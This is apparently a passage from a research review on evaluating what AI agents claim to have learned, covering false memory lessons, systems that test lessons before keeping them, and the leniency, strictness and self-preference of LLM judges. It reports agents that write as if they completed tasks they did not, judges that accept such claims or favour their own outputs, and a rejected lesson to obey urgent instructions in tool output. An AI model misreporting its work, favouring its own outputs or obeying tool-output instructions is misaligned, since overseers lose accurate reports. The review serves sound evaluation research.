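Some rules are too vague to predict anything. In one Eleusis game, where the true rule was that ranks repeat in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed a long rule about spades, diamonds and matching ranks, and ended it by saying that otherwise the pattern breaks at position 8 "with new rules". It never stated those new rules, so a translator that must always return a working function has to invent them.

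The translator should therefore be able to answer "no prediction" for some or all cases. An evaluator can also ask for several independent translations and run them on the same cases. If one translation of "in numerical order" accepts 3, 3, 5 and another rejects it, the agent's sentence is ambiguous about that case. The evaluator can then ask the agent what it meant before revealing the answer.

Other rules are clear but hard to write as code. A short program can check whether a number is even, but not whether something is food. *TellOnce* therefore sorts rules into four groups. It uses code to check simple rules and a model to check rules that require interpretation. A clear rule with no reliable check still guides the agent, but *TellOnce* entirely leaves out any rule whose meaning remains ambiguous.

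Using a model to check each case has some of the same weaknesses as using one as the judge. In the word game, the models decided both whether sets of three items fitted the true rule and whether guesses were correct. GLM-5 was about equally reliable at the two tasks, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.76.

Trials can also be expensive, slow or dangerous. An evaluator who can run only a few should use each one to test a case where the stated rule and a plausible alternative predict different outcomes. Noise makes a small number of trials even less informative. If the environment gives a misleading result 5% of the time, a correct rule will pass all 20 of 20 trials only about 36% of the time, so one failure doesn't prove the rule wrong.

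Finally, an agent may predict well without using the rule it states. In *ExplorationBench*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI systems explore AlienCode, a small programming language whose manual is wrong in many places. For example, the language silently alters every whole number in a program, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. After each round of exploration, the systems listed the rules they believed to be true and wrote programs for 70 held-out tasks, and an interpreter ran the programs to check them.

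A system solved a task 73.4% of the time when it had correctly stated every rule the task required, and 34.6% of the time when it had stated a required rule incorrectly. Some of the successes in the second group could come from mistakes in grading the stated rules, but solving a task doesn't prove that the stated rules are right.

Failing the tasks doesn't prove that an agent's stated rules are wrong, either. Systems that were given the complete list of correct rules before any exploration solved between 28.6% and 85.2% of the tasks, depending on the system. The tasks measure what an agent can do with its knowledge, including how well it can program. To find out whether the stated rules are true, an evaluator would need to turn them into an interpreter for AlienCode and compare its output with the real interpreter's.

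## Testing lessons when nobody knows the true rule

An agent that works through a long series of tasks can save lessons from its runs in memory and read them before later tasks. A lesson is a learning claim with advice attached, such as "to reschedule a meeting, edit the existing event". The agent acts on the lesson even though there is usually no answer key to check it against.

### How a false lesson arises

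After a run, an agent often knows only whether it succeeded, and sometimes not even that. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result doesn't show which of the run's many actions caused the outcome. The agent has to guess, and chance can mislead it, because the outcome doesn't always reflect how good its choices were.

An agent can also explain a failure wrongly. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it anyway, the system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. Its lesson is that later agents should reorder the steps and try the certificate again.

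Other lessons are right about the original case but too broad. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentions "reschedule". That lesson fails when the user wants a second event or only wants to change a reminder.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether such lessons affect later decisions. They picked new customer-service tasks for which the memory returned a lesson that human annotators had confirmed was false, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions.

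| The false lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| left in memory | 50% | 40% |
| removed | 30% | 55% |
| corrected | 20% | 65% |

The researchers chose these tasks because a false lesson came up in them, so the results show that false lessons can do harm but not how often they do.

Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 184 of them to the agent's memory. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and valid but out of scope in 41. In another 45 the agent misused a valid lesson, and in 28 it followed one lesson when memory held a better one. So even a perfect check of whether each lesson was true and in scope would have addressed only 111 of the 355 failures.

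### Lessons from chance outcomes

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how much one chance outcome can change an agent's next decision. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that do the same job. A log showed how often each tool had succeeded. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse tool in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it should hardly affect the agent's choice.

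In Nakayashiki's experiment, a script generated a previous run and set both the tool used and the outcome. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the published instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model was given the log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. Nakayashiki published the design and analysis code before collecting any answers.

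The memory item was the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant fact | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
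| better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

Within each row, the models had the same log and the same previous result, so the differences come from the memory item. Reporting the failure had almost no effect by itself, and neither did the failure lesson when the previous run had succeeded. Together they raised the rate to 11.6%. The experiment had no memory item that only repeated that the tool had failed, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

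Some of these choices may be defensible, because in half of the tasks a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. The effect in those tasks was about 18 percentage points. It was about 4 points in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect, though an agent without such a clear log might be easier to mislead.

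The models also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The wording of a model's lessons doesn't reliably predict which tool it will choose. Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its failure lessons, even though it never chose that tool after a chance failure. Grok 4.7 chose it about 10% of the time without ever naming it.

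One of Qwen's lessons was that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. This is sensible, and a judge asked whether it was true might well accept it. But in the next session, the agent applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked the worse tool. A check therefore has to examine how an agent uses a lesson as well as the lesson itself.

Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's failure instruction may be part of the cause, because the writer has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent the failure. Adding a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successful and failed runs, with the option of recommending no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so these changes might also stop an agent from learning that a tool really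 has broken.

Repeating the run is a more direct check. If failures are independent, a tool that works 84% of the time fails three times in a row only about 0.4% of the time.

### Trying a lesson before keeping it

Tang and colleagues built Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, a system that tests each lesson before adding it to memory. A model first rewrites the lesson as a hypothesis with four parts.

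| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The user asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and both dates. |
| Behaviour change | Select round-trip mode before searching, fill in both dates, and check both flights before booking. |
| Expected effect | The booking record shows a round trip with valid outbound and return flights. |
| Verifier | A program that inspects the booking database. |

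The system then applies the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three sets of cases. The first set has eight cases where the lesson should help. The second has sixteen cases that test whether the agent applies the lesson too broadly, including requests near the edge of the precondition and decoys that look similar but need a different action. The third has sixteen cases the agent already solves.

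Let Δ(x) be the change in the verifier's score on case x, where scores run from 0 to 1. The gain G is the average change over the set T of cases where the lesson should help. The regression damage D is the average loss over the set R of cases already solved:

$$G = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\Delta(x), \qquad D = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\max(0, -\Delta(x))$$

D counts only losses, so an improvement on one solved case can't hide damage to another. The third statistic, the falsification failure rate, is the share of overreach cases where the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. (A decoy that needs a one-way ticket should not end in a round-trip booking, so the second condition presumably applies only where the lesson does.)

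The system keeps a lesson if the gain is at least 0.03, the failure rate at most 5% and the regression damage at most 0.01. If the gain is high enough but the lesson fails on cases that a narrower precondition could exclude, the system narrows it once and tests it again. It rejects everything else. Tang and colleagues give three examples:

| Lesson | Overreach cases failed | Regression damage | Decision |
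|---|---|---|---|
| Book round trips as described above | 0 of 16 | 0.6% | keep |
| Edit the existing event whenever a request mentions "reschedule" | 3 of 16 | 2.7% | narrow |
| The same, but only if exactly one event matches and the user wants to change its time | 0 of 16 | 0.8% | keep |
| Follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request | 5 of 16 | 4.9% | reject |

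Narrowing the calendar lesson reduced its gain from 10.4% to 7.6%, a modest price for removing the failures.

With 16 cases, a single failure is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows no failures. A lesson that fails on one such case in ten would still pass about 19% of the time. Tang and colleagues also derive a stricter rule that accounts for the small number of cases, but the system's standard rule uses the raw rates.

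In one run, the system considered 380 lessons and kept 104. It rejected another 101 that had enough gain but failed on average 22.8% of the overreach cases. A system that tested only for improvement would have kept almost as many of these risky lessons as good ones. When the researchers retested a sample of lessons with different random seeds, the kept lessons nearly always helped, while the rejected ones often switched between helping and hurting. Repeating the tests therefore gives some protection against keeping lessons that helped only by luck.

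The next table compares the full system with weaker versions of it and with Agentic Context Engineering, which keeps revising a playbook of advice. All figures are percentages.

| System | Gain | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Kept lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Model judge instead of executable checks | 10.1 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
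| No overreach cases | 11.7 | 18.6 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| No cases already solved | 12.2 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Agentic Context Engineering | 10.8 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 7.9 |

The last column gives the share of kept lessons that made the agent worse on held-out cases, not the share of harmful lessons that the system missed. The regression damage of 1.3% is above the system's limit of 1%, so it can't be the average for kept lessons on the cases used to admit them. It may come from new cases or include rejected lessons.

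Replacing the executable checks with a model judge (second row) raised the share of harmful lessons from 3.6% to 9.4%, nearly as much as leaving out the overreach cases did. It also lowered the agent's average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, from 78.8 to 74.1. The full system and the playbook method used DeepSeek-V3.1, an old model, so a current judge might do better.

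The full system's results depend on having a program that can check success. The system uses a case only if its verifier, which might inspect a database or run unit tests, gives a stable score. It can test a lesson about filling in a booking form, but it can test one about calming an angry customer only if someone can write a program that recognises success.

### Letting models vet the lessons

Zhu and colleagues use models to review lessons in a system called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and writes one to three lessons. The two models that attempted the task then review each lesson against the task's rules and the record of all four runs. The system stores a lesson only if both approve, and it doesn't rerun the task to check whether the lesson works.

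The researchers compared the reviewers' decisions with human labels on a pool of lessons, 80% of which were correct.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of kept lessons that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; all are kept | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewer A alone | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Reviewer B alone | 88% | 68% | 91.7% |
| Both must approve | 82% | 88% | 96.5% |
| Random choice of the same number | 68% | 32% | 80% |

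Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson removed most of the false lessons, but also nearly one in five correct ones. Reviewer A accepted 40% of the false lessons, reviewer B accepted 32%, and both accepted 12%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have accepted about 13%, so on this pool two different models worked about as well as two independent reviewers. Zhu and colleagues warn that different models may share errors, so this might not hold for other tasks.

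The 96.5% also depends on most of the candidate lessons being correct. If half of them were false, only about 87% of the kept lessons would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

In a separate comparison, human annotators looked for stored lessons that endorsed a mistake from the original run. They found this in 5% of lessons from Execute-Distill-Verify, 11% from the best competing method and 22% from agents that only reflected on their own runs. On new tasks in three customer-service domains, agents using the system's lessons succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the best competitor and 76.4% without memory. Much of this gain probably comes from comparing several runs, because adding the vote raised success only from 87.1% to 88.6% in a test on tasks the system had already seen.

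The review prompt has two weaknesses. It puts the official rules and earlier lessons in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an old false lesson for a rule. It also includes instructions to reject advice that is obvious, repetitive or wordy, so a rejection doesn't show that a lesson is false.

### Linking lessons to evidence and counting results

In WikiTrace, a system built by Lee and colleagues, agents check lessons only when they need them. Each lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The prompt tells the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. In a crafting game, for example, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the method worked, and used it.

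The researchers gave another agent the same lessons without the links to isolate the links' effect. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 90.2 with links, 87.0 without links and 79.5 with no memory at all. The agent with links failed on 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for the agent without links. When run again with no memory, the agent failed on 9.7% of these tasks, so a good part of the apparent harm from memory is ordinary variation between runs.

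A link lets an agent check a lesson but doesn't verify it. An agent reading an old run can overlook contradictions and untried cases, just as judges reading logs can. The record of one run also can't show whether a failure was bad luck. Some of the models in Nakayashiki's experiment followed the misleading lesson even when given hundreds of past results.

Another approach is to count how often the agent succeeds or fails after using a lesson. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a system that keeps a running count of how often each lesson is used, helps and hurts. It counts a lesson as helping when the agent retrieves it and then succeeds, and as hurting when the agent retrieves it and then fails. Lessons with bad records become candidates for deletion.

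These counts are only as reliable as the verdicts they are based on. The agent's own model writes the judges from public material, such as the task rules, and then does the judging. The judges can read the final state of the environment, which helps, but if they rely on the same false assumption as the agent, they may count its mistakes as successes.

The counts would be hard to interpret even if every verdict were correct. The agent retrieves up to five lessons for each task, and all of them get the same credit. A lesson about difficult tasks will also collect more failures than one about easy tasks, however good it is. Chance can also hide a bad lesson. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, and a bad lesson lowers this to 60%. After ten uses, the bad lesson still has about a one in six chance of showing at least eight successes, the average for a lesson that has no effect.

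SelfSuite improved on the plain agent without using any labels. But Asgari and colleagues also removed its components in turn, and performance fell in every repetition only when they removed the second attempt, which the agent makes after its judges reject the first, so the results give little support for the counts themselves.

An evaluator can make such counts more informative by withholding each lesson on a random half of the tasks where the agent would have retrieved it. Easy and hard tasks should be spread evenly between the two halves, so comparing the agent's results on them shows the lesson's effect.

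### What each check can support

The studies measure different kinds of harm on different tasks, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which method works best. Only Tang and colleagues compared executable checks with a model judge in the same system.

| Check | Measured result | What an evaluator can say about a lesson that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs with executable checks | 3.6% of kept lessons did harm, against 9.4% with a model judge | Following it helped in cases like those tried and did little damage to the solved cases tested. |
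| Approval by two models | 3.5% of kept lessons were false, against 20% before review | Two models think it agrees with the rules and the recorded runs. |
| Link to the original run | Failures on tasks usually solved fell from 6.5% to 4.5% | An agent or a person can look up what it was based on. |
| Count of later results | Only the second attempt mattered in every repetition | The agent has often succeeded after retrieving it. |

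None of these checks shows that the explanation in a lesson is true. An agent might write that it should select round-trip mode before entering the dates because changing the mode erases them. The advice could pass every trial even if the form never erases anything, because following it still produces the right booking. To find out whether the agent has learned how the form works, someone would have to enter the dates first, change the mode, and see whether the dates disappear.

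## Leniency towards wrong and incomplete rules

When Tang and colleagues used a model judge instead of executable checks, a larger share of the lessons they kept did harm. Judges often err in this direction. A lenient judge accepts nearly all correct claims but also many wrong ones, so its sensitivity is high and its specificity is low. (A judge that is merely careless makes both kinds of mistake.)

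Leniency causes the most errors when most claims are wrong, as early claims about a rule usually are. In the 1960 experiment, only 6 of the 28 first announcements were right. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would probably have accepted all 6 correct rules and 16 or 17 of the 22 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the rules it accepted would have been wrong. Wrong rules are hard to recognize from their wording, because they are often close to the correct rule and agents tend to state them confidently.

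### Evidence that judges accept too much

Those two percentages come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the National University of Singapore. In it, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 453 invalid, usually because the suggestion was incorrect or referred to code that wasn't there.

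Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). About a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges. These models are old now, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current judges.

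In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 newer judges on a task closer to judging an incomplete rule. Agents attempted tasks on computers and phones, and each judge read the agent's actions and reasoning, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers settled disagreements, which gave 440 successes and 579 failures.

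The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. Many of the failures in this set read like completed tasks, so they are a reasonable stand-in for near-miss rules. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Sensitivity, all runs | Specificity, all runs | Sensitivity, hard runs | Specificity, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
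| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

All but a few of the judges are lenient. Across all judges, two thirds of errors came from accepting an incomplete task. In one failed run, the task required a particular terminal command that never appeared on the screen, but the agent wrote as if it had finished the work. Sun and colleagues report that this kind of error makes up at least 48% of every judge's mistakes, but their own figures contradict this for GPT-5.2. It wrongly accepted about 45 runs and wrongly rejected about 119, so even if all 45 were incomplete tasks, they would be only 27% of its errors.

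An earlier study found the same weakness in a much simpler setting. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models mark answers to trivia questions with the accepted answers in front of them. They described each judge with two numbers. P_c is the probability that it reaches the right verdict, and P₊ is the probability that it says "correct" the rest of the time. This gives:

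$$\text{false acceptance rate} = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

GPT-4 had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, so it accepted roughly 9% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of correct ones. Llama-2 70B accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected less than 1% of correct ones. JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, accepted only 6% of wrong answers but rejected 26% of correct ones.

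The result most relevant to learning claims is that GPT-4 marked only 34% of underspecified answers as wrong, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. For example, one question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as wrong because it didn't specify which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth. A rule that leaves out a condition is underspecified in a similar way.

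Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, measured leniency in points instead of verdicts. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions, such as what Iraqis call their 25,000-dinar banknote, and graded 302 answers from three models. Five judges then graded the answers using the same list of criteria. The table shows how far above or below the human score each judge was on average, and the average size of the gap regardless of direction.

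| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Average size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 |

Four of the five judges were lenient. GPT-5.4 was close to neutral on average, but its score still differed from the human score by about 10 points on a typical answer. Abdoli and colleagues suggest that judges gave weak answers too much credit for superficially correct details and gave strong, nuanced answers too little credit.

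Part of the measured leniency probably comes from the study's design. The criteria for each answer included a list of the errors its human grader had found in it. On those items a judge could disagree with the human only by missing an error, which raises the score. Each answer also had only one human grader, and the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so a difference of zero between a judge's scores and the human scores means only that the judge was as lenient as those graders.

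### Judges that are too strict

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean fire-safety law, found the opposite problem. It used questions that members of the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o answered the questions, then judged each of its answers by comparing it with the official one. Two of the researchers then rated GPT-4o's answers. The table gives each outcome as a share of all cases.

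| | People rated the answer correct | People rated the answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge rejects** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly rejected twelve times as many answers as it wrongly accepted, partly because most of the answers were correct. It was also strict, rejecting 15% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 85%) but accepting only 3% of incorrect ones (a specificity of 97%).

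Many of the false rejections occurred when the official answer was short. The judge treated that answer as complete and marked down responses that gave more specific details, even when they were right. It also rejected some correct responses that were less detailed than the official answer.

The same GPT-4o was clearly lenient when judging computer tasks, where it accepted 96.8% of the successes but caught only 69.0% of the failures. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will be as lenient on a new task as it was on an earlier one.

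| Study | What the judge can compare the claim with | What the prompt asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | the student's program, a proposed fix and test results | whether the feedback accurately addresses the mistake | lenient |
| Sun and colleagues | the agent's actions, reasoning and last screenshots | whether the agent "reasonably completed" the task | mostly lenient |
| Thakur and colleagues | a list of accepted answers | whether the answer is correct | mostly lenient, especially on partial answers |
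| Abdoli and colleagues | a list of required points and errors | a verdict on each item | four judges lenient, one near neutral |
| Chae and colleagues | an official answer | whether the answer is correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" | strict |

A judge with a reference answer seems able to be strict, but it can still be lenient, as the trivia judges were. The wording of the prompt probably matters too. "Sufficiently comprehensive" may lead a judge to reject anything short of the official answer, while "reasonably completed" may lead it to overlook gaps. A general warning isn't enough to prevent leniency. The prompt in *OSReward* included a warning that the agent's history might falsely claim success, and most of the judges were lenient anyway.

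The judge model also matters. All 27 judges in *OSReward* used the same prompt, but their specificity ranged from 46% to 92%. None of these studies varied only the reference answer or only the strictness of the prompt, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict about an agent's claim to have learned a rule probably depends on what the evaluator gives it. A judge given only the log of the agent's trials is likely to pass rules that leave something out, because it has no complete answer to compare them with. If the judge is also given the true rule, "all even", it might reject "all three numbers are even, and zero and negative numbers count" because the true rule doesn't mention zero or negative numbers.

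### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that judges notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. The trivia results fit this, and the paired medical notes from Fox and colleagues support it fairly directly.

Judges may also put too much trust in the agent's own account. Sun and colleagues tested this in part by removing text from the input of twelve judges. Without the agent's actions and reasoning, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. Without the reasoning alone, 11.6% changed and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. (Rerunning a judge on the same input with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.)

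The researchers conclude that this reliance on the text explains the leniency. But the experiment shows only that judges use the text. Accuracy fell without it, so the text must help more often than it misleads. A better test would delete only the agent's closing claim of success and count how many more failures the judges caught.

The judge may also lack the evidence it needs. When Sun and colleagues applied eight judges to an existing benchmark of desktop tasks, the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% once runs were longer than 16 steps. They suggest that five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that an agent finished a long task. On their own benchmark, though, varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen made little difference to accuracy, so long runs may be hard for other reasons.

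Weaker judges also tend to be more lenient. Llama-2 70B was far more lenient than GPT-4 on the trivia questions, and the small open models in *OSReward* accepted almost everything. A judge that can't tell whether a claim is right may accept it by default. This is only a correlation, and it has exceptions. Jain and colleagues found that models that human users rated highly could still be poor at catching invalid feedback.

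Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias". The name suggests that the bias comes from training models to please people, but they didn't test this. Their prompt may also have contributed, because the part of its worked example shown in the paper classifies the feedback as valid. They report no comparison with an example of invalid feedback.

### Making a judge stricter

Letting a minority of judges reject a claim can reduce leniency. When Jain and colleagues rejected feedback only if a majority of their 14 judges called it invalid, they caught just 19.2% of the invalid items. When four votes were enough to reject an item, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

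The paper doesn't report what would happen if a single judge could reject an item, but its other results limit the possibilities. Between 71% and 74% of the invalid items were recognised as invalid by at least one judge, so the panel would reject that many. All 14 judges accepted 58% of the valid items. Some of the other valid items lacked a usable verdict from at least one judge, so the panel would keep somewhere between 58% and 95.5% of valid items. The loss of valid items could be severe, and the panel would still accept any invalid item that every judge missed.

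Jain and colleagues chose the four-judge threshold because it gave the best estimate of how much of each model's feedback was valid. At that threshold the panel wrongly accepted about 313 items and wrongly rejected about 248, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total. They would not cancel if most claims were wrong, so an evaluator should choose the threshold using labelled claims that resemble the ones to be judged.

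Training had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 examples whose labels came from strong judges that agreed with one another. They then trained it further on about 3,100 runs, most of them failures that looked like successes. The next table compares the results with those for rejection by a minority.

| Remedy | Where measured | Wrong items rejected | Correct items accepted |
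|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 14 judges can reject, instead of a majority | code feedback | 19.2% → 30.9% | 95.5% afterwards |
| Any one of 14 judges can reject | code feedback | 71–74% afterwards | 58–95.5% afterwards |
| Training a small judge | all computer runs | 59.9% → 86.0% | 98.9% → 86.6% |
| Training a small judge | hard computer runs | 14.1% → 57.6% | 97.7% → 66.3% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many claims are wrong. Suppose the trained judge's rates on all computer runs held for 1,000 learning claims, with the same proportion correct as among the first announcements in 1960. Training would then stop 205 more wrong claims, but also 26 more correct ones. If 900 of the claims were correct, it would stop 26 more wrong claims and 111 more correct ones.

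The simpler remedies change the prompt, but there is little evidence that they help. Explicit reject criteria, such as the notes that Jhaveri and colleagues wrote for each hidden rule, list near misses that the judge should reject. Nobody in these studies compared the same judge with and without them. They can also cause false rejections if they are too broad, like the ban on divisibility in the note for "all even". In tests by Thakur and colleagues, longer, more detailed guidelines slightly improved agreement with people for the strongest judges but reduced it for the weaker ones.

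Sun and colleagues suggest telling the judge to verify completion explicitly, but they leave testing this to future work. The most similar method that has been tested is the fact-by-fact check of the medical notes, which still missed most omissions and wrongly flagged a few sound notes. Before giving a verdict on a learning claim, the judge could list every condition in the true rule and look for the words in the claim that cover each one.

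Requiring the judge to search for a counterexample before it accepts a claim has also not been tested as a way to reduce leniency. The judge may invent one, just as models suggested missing answers for lists that were already complete. In a benchmark, though, the program for the true rule can show whether the case fits that rule. If the stated rule is also available as a program, code can check whether the two rules disagree on the case, so an invented counterexample wastes only the time needed to run the check.

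The harm from a false rejection also depends on what happens next. It is fairly small in the number game, where an agent with the right rule can announce it again in different words. It is greater when the agent learns of the verdict, as in the word game, because a mistaken "no" may lead it to abandon a correct rule. When most claims are wrong and the judge is reasonably strict, few claims will pass, so the evaluator can run a held-out test on each one that does.

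## Self-preference and sensitivity to wording

A lenient judge raises every agent's score, but errors that depend on who wrote the claim or how it is worded can also change which agent scores highest.

### Self-preference and deserved preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own output above other text that people consider equally good, and tests for it. Benchmark builders had already noticed that models seemed to favour their own text.

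GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other models and by people. When two models judged the same pair of summaries, the probabilities they gave to their own being better added up to more than 1 on average. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance, at least one of them is overrating its own summary. Training a model to recognise its own summaries also made it favour them more.

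A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference was greatest on questions the judge had answered badly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference on open-ended tasks by subtracting a trusted judgment of each response from the judge's own score.

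An evaluator can test a judge for self-preference by looking only at the wrong learning claims in a benchmark. The judge should reject all of these, so without self-preference it should accept its own wrong claims no more often than those from other sources.

### How controlled studies hold quality fixed

Even among wrong answers, difficulty can look like self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, and may vote for its own answer because it can't tell which one is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over a fixed opponent, self-preference is the average of

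$$s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65% and other models' wrong answers about 42%, so only 23 points were self-preference. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and other models' slightly more.

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, but the results varied widely between judges. On the maths problems, the reduction averaged 99%, partly because judges that favoured other models' wrong answers offset judges that favoured their own. Qwen2.5 72B still had an excess of 20 points, although on only 20 problems.

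Another method keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older model families compare answers from all four. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures whether judges favour answers from other models in their own family.

The obvious calculation compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 points and the Yi judge didn't favour its family at all. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same answers, the two families showed the same preference:

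| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Judges assigned about twice the per-token probability to answers from models in their own family as to other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes it.

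In all these studies, judges chose between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) covers a task closer to judging claims about learning. Judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on one criterion at a time, and programs supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

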